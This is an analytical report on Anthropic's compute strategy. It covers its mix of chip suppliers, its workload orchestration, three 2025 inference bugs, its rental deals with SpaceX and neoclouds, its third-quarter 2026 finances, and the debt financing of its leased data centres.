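SemiAnalysis argued that the previous-generation Trainium2 suited reinforcement learning. Nvidia's GB200 had 3.85 times its arithmetic speed and 2.75 times its memory bandwidth, but Trainium2 was competitive on cost per unit of bandwidth. That matters because most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating the model's many attempts at a task. The argument is plausible but unproven, because SemiAnalysis relied on its own cost estimates and did not show data from Anthropic's workloads.

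Semafor reported that Amazon tried to make up for Trainium2 being a weaker chip by designing the whole data centre around it. The same approach explains much of the improvement in Trainium3. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon promised more than four times the computing power of Trainium2 and nearly four times the memory bandwidth. Those figures compare complete systems, and the new system holds 144 chips instead of 64, so bandwidth per chip rose only about 1.7-fold.

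Links between chips matter most in training, when thousands of chips have to combine their results after every step. Ironwood's very large groups are an advantage here, and *Scaling Claude*, a Google Cloud conference session on Anthropic's use of TPUs, presented training and performance per watt as the main reasons for choosing them. Trainium groups are smaller, so a big run has to use slower connections between groups. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Amazon's Project Rainier is spread over three states. Engineers usually handle such distances by dividing the work so that the sites exchange data less often.

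Nvidia's CUDA software has had the longest time to mature, which helps researchers who want to test an idea quickly. Most companies that rent out accelerators at short notice offer Nvidia's. The links between Nvidia's chips are also fast, at 1.8 terabytes a second for each Blackwell GPU, according to gentic.news. AMD's chips have large memories, which should suit long coding sessions, but Anthropic has not disclosed which jobs it runs on them.

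Anthropic uses each of the three older families, Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, both to train and to run Claude, according to a partnership announcement it wrote, quoted in mpt.solutions' *Renting Compute From Three Clouds Is the Default Now*.

### Deciding which chips do which work

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the software that assigns work to different chips and suppliers a "proprietary orchestration layer". Forlini reported that it covers all four chip families and that Anthropic says it lowers costs.

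How the software makes its choices is not public. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on Anthropic's technology, has collected the few details outsiders know about the system that serves customers. Anthropic uses Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, and apparently JAX, a programming library from Google. It sends a conversation back to the same server where possible, to use the prompt cache, and keeps separate groups of machines for very long conversations.

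Large computing services generally assign work to machines on two timescales, and Anthropic probably does too. Over days or weeks, planners reserve machines for training and decide where to load each model. For each request, a router then has a few milliseconds to choose a machine that already holds the right model.

Suppose a company in Frankfurt sends Claude a long coding session, and its contract requires processing in Europe. The router rules out machines outside Europe, then those that are full or don't have enough free memory for the session. Say that leaves one group of Trainium chips, which costs $20 an hour and produces 40 million tokens an hour, and one group of Nvidia GPUs, which costs $36 an hour and produces 90 million. Trainium costs 50 cents per million tokens and Nvidia 40 cents, so the Nvidia GPUs are cheaper to use despite their higher hourly price.

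Minimum commitments can reverse that answer. If Anthropic must pay Amazon for the Trainium group even when the chips sit idle, but pays for the Nvidia group by the hour, it should fill the Trainium group first. If it has already paid for both, the hourly prices no longer matter, and it should consider what other work each machine could do instead.

That can mean giving a job to the slower chip. Suppose that in an hour a TPU group can do 10 units of training or 10 of customer work, and an Nvidia group can do 12 units of training or 18 of customer work. The Nvidia group is better at both. If it does the training and the TPUs serve customers, Anthropic gets 12 units of training and 10 of customer work. If they swap, Anthropic loses two units of training and gains eight of customer work. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, presumably had gains like this in mind when he said that varied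 hardware let the company "map the right workloads to the right hardware".

Most of the work Anthropic has to assign to chips is its own. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Small research jobs can fill gaps in chip use, since many can wait an hour and run in any country. A large training run is much harder to move. Its chips constantly exchange results, so in practice they all come from one family. Moving the run to another family requires preparing new software and checking that the arithmetic still agrees closely enough.

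A request for a model can go to any machine that has that model loaded, but engineers must first make the model work on that machine's family of chips. The prospectus's description of Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool" is therefore only partly true.

### AMD becomes a major supplier

On 22 July 2026, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to two gigawatts of its MI450 series GPUs and would begin deploying the first gigawatt in the first half of 2027. They will come in Helios racks, which combine MI455X GPUs with AMD's own CPUs and networking. Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* reports that the announcement was the first confirmation that Anthropic already used the older MI355X. AMD was therefore already Anthropic's fourth chip family before the agreement, though probably a small part of its computing capacity.

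The second gigawatt has no date. BTW Media noted that the announcement gives no chip count, price or guaranteed revenue for AMD. It is also unclear who will own the machines. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* calls the deal a purchase, but AMD wrote only that Anthropic would "deploy" the GPUs, so a cloud company or a special purpose vehicle could be the buyer.

AMD also committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Two gigawatts would cost around $70 billion to $100 billion to build at 2026 prices, so the full $5 billion would cover 5 to 7 per cent of that. In AMD's earlier six-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, OpenAI received warrants (rights to buy shares) for up to about 10 per cent of AMD.

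In both deals AMD gave up something valuable to win a famous customer. The investment bank Jefferies estimated in late 2024 that AMD had about 5 per cent of the accelerator market. Buyers hesitate to choose AMD partly because so much AI software was written for Nvidia, and seeing a model like Claude run on AMD's chips at this scale would reassure them.

The two companies plan to use Claude to adapt Anthropic's workloads to AMD's GPUs and to speed up development of ROCm. AMD will also adopt Claude across its engineering teams. Three months earlier, Fortune (2026) had quoted a senior AI executive at AMD who called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

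If Claude can write most of the code for a new chip, adding another chip family will take much less work. The time spent on testing may not fall much, though, since checking Claude's rewrite of the Messages API took far longer than coding it.

### Three faults in 2025

Anthropic had already learned how hard that checking can be. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate faults that overlapped for about a week.

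| Fault | Hardware | Reach | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | No family named | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August, with the fix complete by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | TPUs | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not disclosed | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty choice of tokens | TPUs | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not disclosed | 25 or 26 August to 12 September |

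The first fault sent some short requests to servers configured for conversations of up to a million tokens. It affected few people until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more requests. The router kept each conversation on the same server, so users sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI.

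The second came from a wrong setting on TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese character, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. This lasted 56.5 hours for the two Opus models, according to an earlier status notice that Willison (2025) cited. Anthropic reversed the change and added a test for unexpected characters before each release.

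The third fault affected how Claude chose its next token. Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and then picks from the most likely ones, which are hard to find quickly when the model is spread over tens of chips. Anthropic therefore used a method called approximate top-k, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. A bug in XLA, the compiler that prepares programs for TPUs, sometimes made this method drop the most likely candidate.

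Anthropic had had a related problem before. Claude computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's processors natively use a more precise 32-bit format, and the compiler converted only some steps to it. Probabilities of 0.3121 and 0.3118, for example, both round to 0.3125 in the 16-bit format but remain distinct in the 32-bit format. Steps that used different formats could therefore rank tokens differently, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped.

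In December 2024 Anthropic had added a workaround for some of these cases. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, but this exposed the bug in the approximate method that the workaround had been hiding. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on what the chip had calculated just before and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and did more of the arithmetic in 32 bits, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

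### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. As a rough example, suppose a test has 1,000 questions and Claude normally gets 80 per cent right. Chance moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points between runs. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests and raises their chance of failing by 20 percentage points, the score drops by 0.16 points, too little to distinguish from chance. In the worst hour of the routing fault, the drop would have been 3.2 points, but only in a test that went through the same router as customers' requests.

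Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Engineers had limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. The reports they did see conflicted because symptoms varied by model and platform, and Anthropic had no good way to match the reports with recent changes to its systems.

Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive, running them continuously on the systems that serve customers, and improving its tools for investigating complaints. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought Anthropic had missed a simpler remedy, unit tests, which automatically check single pieces of code. He saw no sign of them and complained that Anthropic planned to rely even more on evaluations. Hearn had a point about the third fault,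 because a unit test that compared the approximate method with an exact one over many batch sizes might have caught the dropped tokens without anyone having to judge Claude's answers.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the software changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 caused similar confusion, because each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. The chips were not the cause this time, and Anthropic wrote that it could immediately confirm that its API and the systems running the models were unaffected. In 2025 it had needed weeks to locate the problem, so the new monitoring may have helped, though Anthropic still took more than a month to trace the product faults.

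### Whether the variety is worth its cost

After the 2025 postmortem, Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether hardware flexibility was worth the damage to Anthropic's development speed and its customers' experience. His employer competes with Anthropic and relies mainly on its own TPUs, but his question was reasonable.

The three faults are weaker evidence for his doubt than they appear. A company with only one kind of chip could have made the routing mistake. A company that used only TPUs could have had the other two faults, and they would have reached all its customers, whereas Anthropic's mix of chips confined them to part of its traffic. But the mix also made the faults harder to recognize and required Anthropic's engineers to know the peculiarities of several compilers instead of one.

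The amount of testing also grows quickly. Six models on three chip families, each with a short-conversation and a long-conversation setup, make 36 combinations to check. A fourth family brings that to 48, and every new model adds eight more. If Anthropic wants to release a model everywhere at once, it has to wait until the model is ready on the slowest family.

The financial cost of the extra engineering is small compared with the compute bill. If 300 engineers worked only on supporting additional chip families, at $2 million each a year, they would cost Anthropic $600 million a year. That is about 1.5 per cent of its spending on compute and infrastructure, which was running at an annual rate of $39 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Slightly better prices or a slightly better match between jobs and chips would cover the cost.

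A small company can't expect the same result. The mpt.solutions article argues that if Anthropic won't depend on one provider, a company of 200 people shouldn't either. But a single engineer at the same cost would use up a fifth of a $10 million annual compute budget. A company with that budget could instead rent the same Nvidia GPUs from two clouds, which protects it against a failure at one without any new chip software.

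Anthropic's ability to choose between chips also helps it negotiate new contracts. *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* (Liang, 2026) describes the strategy as a signal to the whole chip industry, because Nvidia can't charge as high a premium to a customer that has working alternatives. This leverage is much weaker once Anthropic has signed a minimum commitment.

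Access to scarce chips was probably the strongest reason to use several kinds in 2026. No single supplier could have delivered everything Anthropic wanted, so Anthropic would have waited longer if it could use only one kind. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the advanced chips in the four families, so a long stoppage there would reduce the supply of all four. But variety still helps in an ordinary shortage. If Nvidia outbids Google for TSMC's production lines, there are fewer TPUs but more GPUs, and Anthropic can use either.

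OpenAI, by contrast, relied mainly on Nvidia for years. It had one main set of chip software to maintain, and its researchers could use each new Nvidia feature as soon as it arrived. It has since arranged to use AMD's GPUs and ten gigawatts of its own chips, designed with Broadcom. In June 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI was developing software to run its models on chips from different providers, and that Sachin Katti, its head of compute, was open to releasing it publicly. OpenAI probably would not take on that work if one family of chips could still meet its needs at an acceptable price.

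Google shows that relying mainly on one family can work at this scale, but Google designs that family itself and doesn't pay another company's profit margin on it. Anthropic has part of this advantage through its work with Amazon on Trainium. The case for a second and third family looks strong for a company that buys most of its chips from others. A fourth adds less, because AMD depends on the same factories as the others and Anthropic can already negotiate with three competing designers. Unlike Google, though, AMD has no popular chatbot to put ahead of Claude when chips are scarce.

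## Capacity rented from SpaceX and newer cloud companies

The chips in the April agreement with Google and Broadcom would not start arriving until 2027, and Amazon could supply only part of what Anthropic needed before then. Anthropic therefore needed another company with spare machines already running. On 6 May it announced that it would take all the capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which gave it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

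SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, in February, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). xAI develops Grok, a competitor to Claude. SpaceX was moving its own training to a newer site, Colossus II, and called the rental a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The GPUs were H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, and Anthropic planned to use them mainly to run Claude for subscribers. Because the machines were already running, Anthropic could start using them within weeks.

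### The price of Colossus

Anthropic did not announce a price, but SpaceX disclosed it two weeks later in the prospectus for its share listing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity was being added. Either company could end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, specified that the right to give notice began only after the first three months. By then the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculated that Anthropic would pay $44 billion to $46 billion if the agreements ran their full term.

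The monthly fee works out at about $5.27 per GPU per hour, 29 per cent more than the April market rate for renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip, even though many of the Colossus chips were older. Rental prices were rising fast that spring, so they may have reached that level by June. Few other sellers could have offered hundreds of thousands of GPUs at once, which probably also raised the price.

A price per megawatt makes it easier to compare deals that use different chips. If the extra GPUs each drew as much power as those at Colossus 1, the whole deal covered about 440 megawatts, and Anthropic was paying roughly $34 million per megawatt per year. HSBC put SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google at $22 million to $50 million per megawatt per year, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

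### Larger agreements with a later exit

Anthropic's prospectus describes several agreements with SpaceX that the two companies signed or amended between May and October. They commit Anthropic to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms that extend into 2029. That total replaces the June figure, so the later deals added about $75 billion.

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
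| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total over the full term | $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

Anthropic expects SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December. The company gives a combined price but not the number of GPUs. At the June price per megawatt, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.1 gigawatts, most of the total capacity OpenAI thought Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

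Either company can still end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but both now have to wait longer before giving it. Cape Fear Advisors also noticed that at $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would not have spent $120.5 billion until the second half of 2029. Either the later agreements run past May 2029, when the original ones were due to end, or Anthropic does not have to spend the full amount.

### What a two-sided exit right is worth

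Anthropic's right to end both agreements makes its commitment much smaller than it looks. If it gave notice on both as early as possible, it would pay between $12 billion and $19 billion from December until the second one ended. It will therefore spend most of the $120.5 billion only if it still wants the machines. But it must pay Google's and Amazon's minimums even if demand for Claude falls.

SpaceX can leave on the same terms, which makes the right to leave less valuable to Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic rents 100 megawatts at $34 million per megawatt per year, or $3.4 billion a year in total. If the market price falls to $20 million, Anthropic can threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowers the total to about $2 billion. If the market price rises to $45 million, SpaceX can make the same threat and ask for $4.5 billion. After the initial period, neither side can count on the agreed price unless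 it is close to the market price.

If Anthropic were the only party that could leave the contract, it would pay $3.4 billion if prices rose and $2 billion if they fell. SpaceX would presumably have charged more for such a contract, if it had agreed to it at all.

How easily each company could recover from a termination also depends on the market for compute. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier AI compute was scarce. Anthropic would have 90 days to replace machines that take a year or more to order and install. SpaceX can therefore use the exit right more easily during a shortage, while Anthropic can use it more easily in a glut, when SpaceX would struggle to find another tenant of that size. The right protects Anthropic well against weak demand, but when demand is strong, Anthropic could lose the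 machines when it most needs them.

The flexibility in Anthropic's SpaceX contract seems to have come from SpaceX, although Krishna Rao has said that Anthropic builds flexibility into its contracts. Musk wrote on X in May that the short term was "our request, not Anthropic’s". SpaceX's contract with Reflection, a developer of open-source AI, supports this. That contract also lets either company leave with 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has disclosed who asked for the longer initial periods in Anthropic's later agreements. The longer periods suit both, because they guarantee income for SpaceX over the winter and machines for Anthropic.

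Google's deal with SpaceX protects it against late delivery, which Anthropic's exit right doesn't do during the initial periods. Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, but it could cancel if SpaceX failed to provide access to the Nvidia chips by the end of September, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

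### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic already rented capacity from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI, but SpaceX can take its machines back sooner. In May, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites that Anthropic uses. The contract allows SpaceX to give notice from early 2027, so it could end the rental if it decided to use those chips for a future Grok model. SpaceX told the regulator that using the capacity for its own models was one of its alternatives.

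The rent gives SpaceX a strong reason not to. A customer that SpaceX calls only "Customer B" supplied about $5.03 billion, or 34.5 per cent, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter. If SpaceX's other revenue changed only by the addition of Google's new payments, Anthropic would supply over 40 per cent of the total.

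In 2027, SpaceX is therefore more likely to use the exit to raise the price than to remove Anthropic. Anthropic's bargaining position will depend on how much of its other capacity has arrived by then.

### Nscale, Lambda and Volta

Over the summer Anthropic also signed contracts with three newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI accelerators, often called neoclouds. It agreed to pay Nscale about $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts, Lambda about $35 billion and Volta $10 billion. Nscale and Lambda have no chatbot that competes with Claude for their chips, but they have much less money than Amazon or Google and rely on borrowing to build.

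Nscale's price of $45 billion over six years, or $7.5 billion a year, for 460 megawatts works out to $16.3 million per megawatt-year. Such a price normally covers the GPUs, building, electricity and operating staff, along with Nscale's interest payments and profit. It is nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million for owning and running a megawatt of servers. The gap is wider if the 460 megawatts is the power of the whole site, including cooling, because Anthropic would then be paying about $21 million for each megawatt of servers.

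Prices generally fall as buyers commit for longer. Except for Anthropic's contract with Nscale, the figures in this table come from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Contract | Length of commitment | Price per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, short contracts | 3 to 6 months | About $40 million |
| SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (HSBC estimate) | 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22 million to $50 million |
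| IREN, recent contracts | 3 years | Over $20 million |
| Nscale with Anthropic | 6 years | $16.3 million |
| Nscale, average | 5 years | $13.5 million |
| IREN with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million |

The contracts involve different chips, dates and ways of measuring power, so small price differences mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss. Anthropic's price from SpaceX, at roughly $34 million, is about double its price from Nscale. Part of the difference is for the right to leave the contract, and part is for having the machines in May instead of later.

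Anthropic can't be sure of receiving everything it ordered from the newer companies. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, which generally means it must try hard but does not have to succeed. Almost all of the Lambda contract, $34.9 billion, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that a draft of the prospectus had put the two contracts together at up to $86 billion, slightly more than the $80 billion total given here.

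In October Musk wrote that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, and predicted that most neoclouds would fail or merge. He sells the same service, so he would benefit if their customers believed him. But Anthropic gives investors a similar but milder warning that if its suppliers' financing becomes unavailable or more expensive, they may deliver capacity late, charge more, or not deliver it.

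If Lambda never secures its building, Anthropic will not owe the $34.9 billion, but it will still need the machines. It might then have to keep renting from SpaceX, which would strengthen SpaceX's position in negotiations.

### The third quarter of 2026

Short-term renting visibly affected Anthropic's accounts between July and September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company returned to an operating loss. Revenue growth from the previous quarter was 47 per cent, down from 144 per cent in the second quarter, while spending on compute and infrastructure grew 77 per cent.

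| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The amended prospectus attributes the loss "primarily" to two items, Rijo reported. The first is $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The second is $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program in which Anthropic matches charitable donations.

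The donation charge is larger than the $1.5 billion swing from profit to loss. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, despite the expensive compute. So the loss alone is poor evidence that Anthropic mismanaged its capacity.

The adjusted operating margin is a better guide, because Anthropic attributes its fall from 19 per cent in the second quarter to 15 per cent in the third primarily to the short-term compute. Applied to each quarter's revenue, these margins imply that adjusted operating profit still rose slightly, from about $2.2 billion to about $2.5 billion.

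Anthropic has not said how much more the short-term compute cost. If the price was double, as the comparison between SpaceX and Nscale suggests, the premium was about $2.5 billion for the quarter. Without it, compute would have cost about 43 cents per dollar of revenue, less than in the second quarter. This fits Anthropic's explanation that its models had become cheaper to run but expensive new capacity offset part of the savings.

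SpaceX probably accounts for most of the $5.0 billion, since Customer B's payments to it came to almost the same amount, but the filings don't establish this. Anthropic does not name the suppliers of its short-term compute in its filing, and SpaceX does not identify Customer B in its own. Even if Bloomberg is right that Customer B is Anthropic, the two figures may not cover the same machines. Anthropic could also have rented from other companies at short notice, and it may not count everything it buys from SpaceX as short-term now that the agreements have longer initial periods.

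### Poor forecasting or a price for flexibility

The high cost of short-term compute is one reason to think Anthropic forecast badly. Such compute made up half of its spending on compute and infrastructure, at perhaps twice the normal price. Its payments to SpaceX are also still rising and will reach $9.3 billion a quarter when all the capacity arrives, even though its quarterly revenue growth slowed from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Anthropic could reasonably say that demand in the first quarter surprised it, but that is a weaker explanation for the agreements it was still signing and enlarging in October.

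But Anthropic would have had to order these machines between about January and July 2025 to have them ready by the third quarter of 2026. At half the short-term price, they would have cost $10 billion a year. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and its revenue for the third quarter of that year was $1.4 billion. It would have had to commit roughly two to ten times its annual revenue to this capacity alone.

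A rough calculation shows how confident Anthropic would have needed to be to order early. A five-year commitment at $10 billion a year comes to $50 billion, all of it wasted if the demand never appears. Renting the same machines for one year at double the price costs an extra $10 billion if the demand does appear. Waiting was therefore the better choice if Anthropic thought there was more than a one in six chance that it would not need the machines. This overstates the risk of ordering early, since Anthropic could have found some use for spare machines, but few people in early 2025 could have been five-sixths certain of the growth that followed.

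Demand was also still well above plan in the third quarter. At the tenfold annual growth Anthropic had planned for, run-rate revenue would have been about $38 billion by mid-August, but actual revenue for the quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Growth had slowed, but Anthropic had not yet caught up with the unexpected growth of early 2026. Renting at short notice is a sensible way to cover such a gap, and the capacity model behind Rao's approach allows for it.

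The defence is less convincing for the compute that customers did not use. Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research, and by Downing's figures, serving customers took less than $3 billion of it in the first half of the year. Anthropic then spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in three months. Even at double the normal price, that would buy nearly as much capacity as it had used to serve customers in the whole first half. Customers may well have used the Colossus machines, but Anthropic chose to rent when it could have served many of those customers by taking machines from research.

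Protecting research from the shortage may have been the right choice, since Anthropic would lose customers later if its models fell behind. But it means that part of the short-term bill came from Anthropic's own decision about how much research to do, and not from customer demand, which it couldn't control.

Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, which gives it another reason to pay for flexibility. A supplier it can leave within months suits that risk much better than one it must pay until 2036. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open. If it does so in 2027, the SpaceX agreements will have been a stopgap. But if it is still renting at this scale after the Google, Broadcom and AMD chips arrive, the surprise of early 2026 will no longer explain the cost.

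The schedule for that handover is tight. SpaceX can give notice on the first agreement in January 2027 and take the machines back by early April, possibly before many of the AMD chips or new TPUs have arrived. If those chips are late, Anthropic may have to accept whatever price SpaceX asks.

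## Leased data centres and the loans behind them

Anthropic can give up the expensive machines it rents from SpaceX only when its own leased data centres are ready, and it began arranging those in November 2025. That month, it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres with Fluidstack (Anthropic, 2025). The first sites, in Texas and New York, would open throughout 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025), this was Anthropic's first big data centre project taken on directly instead of through a cloud company.

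Others supplied most of the money for the plan, which Anthropic called an investment. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, with $15.2 billion for buildings and $34.5 billion for chips. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were relying on the commitments of a far smaller company than the one that listed in November.

### Fluidstack and the five sites

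Fluidstack, which is based in Britain, rents each data centre from the project company that owns it, then charges Anthropic for the space and for installing and running the equipment. Anthropic said it chose Fluidstack because it could move fast. Lockwood also lists a €10 billion agreement between Fluidstack and the French government for a supercomputer site.

Epoch AI identified five sites. The last column divides each site's debt by its server power.

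| Site | Developer | Server power | Project debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
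| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt includes about $14 million per megawatt for everything except the computing hardware. At that cost, loans cover 55 to 60 per cent of the first three sites and about 95 per cent of River Bend and Meridian Arc. Either those two sites cost more to build, or their lenders accepted a much smaller contribution from the developers.

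TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 all started as bitcoin miners, so they already controlled sites with large power connections. A new connection can take years to get, which makes these sites far more valuable than land without one. Using several developers also let work go ahead in several places at once. The leased TPUs will reportedly go to New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

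### Lake Mariner, step by step

At Lake Mariner, in New York State, TeraWulf provided the land, the power connection and the permits, and it manages construction. Its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion from institutional investors at 7.75 per cent, which comes to $248 million a year in interest. They are spending the money on buildings, which they will own and have pledged as collateral. TeraWulf has promised to fund the completion of the buildings.

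As each building is finished, Fluidstack starts paying the rent that repays the loan. The lease initially runs for ten years, with two options to extend it by five years each. Fluidstack's income from the site comes from Anthropic.

Lenders had little reason to rely on Fluidstack alone, so Google agreed to guarantee the rent. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, TeraWulf gave Google rights to acquire its shares. Google also benefits because it designs the chips that Anthropic is leasing and owns part of Anthropic. It has made many similar guarantees, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, put its guarantees of data centre rent at $44 billion.

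Google's support for each building begins only when that building's lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish construction. TeraWulf is small for a project of this size, with revenue of $34 million and a net loss of about $428 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf*. If the whole site opened six months late, the project companies would owe $124 million in interest for those months and collect no rent. Epoch AI thinks the 7.75 per cent rate reflects the risk of such delays and the limits on Google's promise.

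### Borrowing for the chips

The chips have a separate owner and separate lenders. A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform is buying more than a gigawatt of TPU racks for Anthropic's five-year lease. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, joined by Blackstone and several global banks.

The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. If deliveries stopped halfway, the lenders would have released roughly half the money and have roughly half the racks as collateral.

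The debt comes in three tranches, which are groups of loans with different rates and different claims on the vehicle's money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment after a default | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

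If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Money from a sale goes to the A1 and A2 investors first, and the B investors get whatever is left. If the sale doesn't cover what the A1 and A2 investors are owed, Broadcom makes up the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found the same guarantee in other companies' filings.

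With Treasury yields at 4 per cent, the vehicle would pay an average of 6 per cent on the full debt, or about $2.1 billion a year in interest. If all the debt carried a rate of 8.5 per cent, it would pay $2.9 billion a year. The difference, close to $900 million a year, is a rough estimate of what Broadcom's backing is worth to Anthropic, whose rent has to cover the interest.

### What the interest rates reveal about Anthropic

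The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B reflects both Broadcom's backing of A2 if Anthropic doesn't pay and the fact that A2 investors get their money before B investors do. Epoch AI therefore calls the gap an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop. That bound holds only for the amounts in this deal. Investors lent $4.5 billion against Anthropic's rent and the racks at 8.5 per cent, but they might have wanted a higher rate to lend all $34.5 billion on the same security.

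The probability of default implied by the gap depends partly on how much investors would recover. Suppose A2 is completely safe and B investors want only the same average return. If they would lose everything in a default, an 8.5 per cent rate compensates for a 2.5 per cent chance of default each year, or about 12 per cent over five years. If they would recover half their money by selling racks, the same rate compensates for a 4.7 per cent chance each year, or about 21 per cent over five years.

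Nobody knows what a used TPU rack will sell for in 2029, so both assumptions are defensible. Investors also want extra return for risky investments that are hard to sell, so their actual estimate was probably lower in each case than the rate implies. Still, some investors were willing to lend billions against Anthropic's rent and the racks, with no guarantor, at interest rates well below what lenders charge a company they expect to fail.

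### If Anthropic stopped paying

The price of the racks mostly determines who would lose money. The table covers a case in which Anthropic stops paying when the vehicle owes the full $34.5 billion, Broadcom chooses a sale, and there are no legal costs or unpaid interest.

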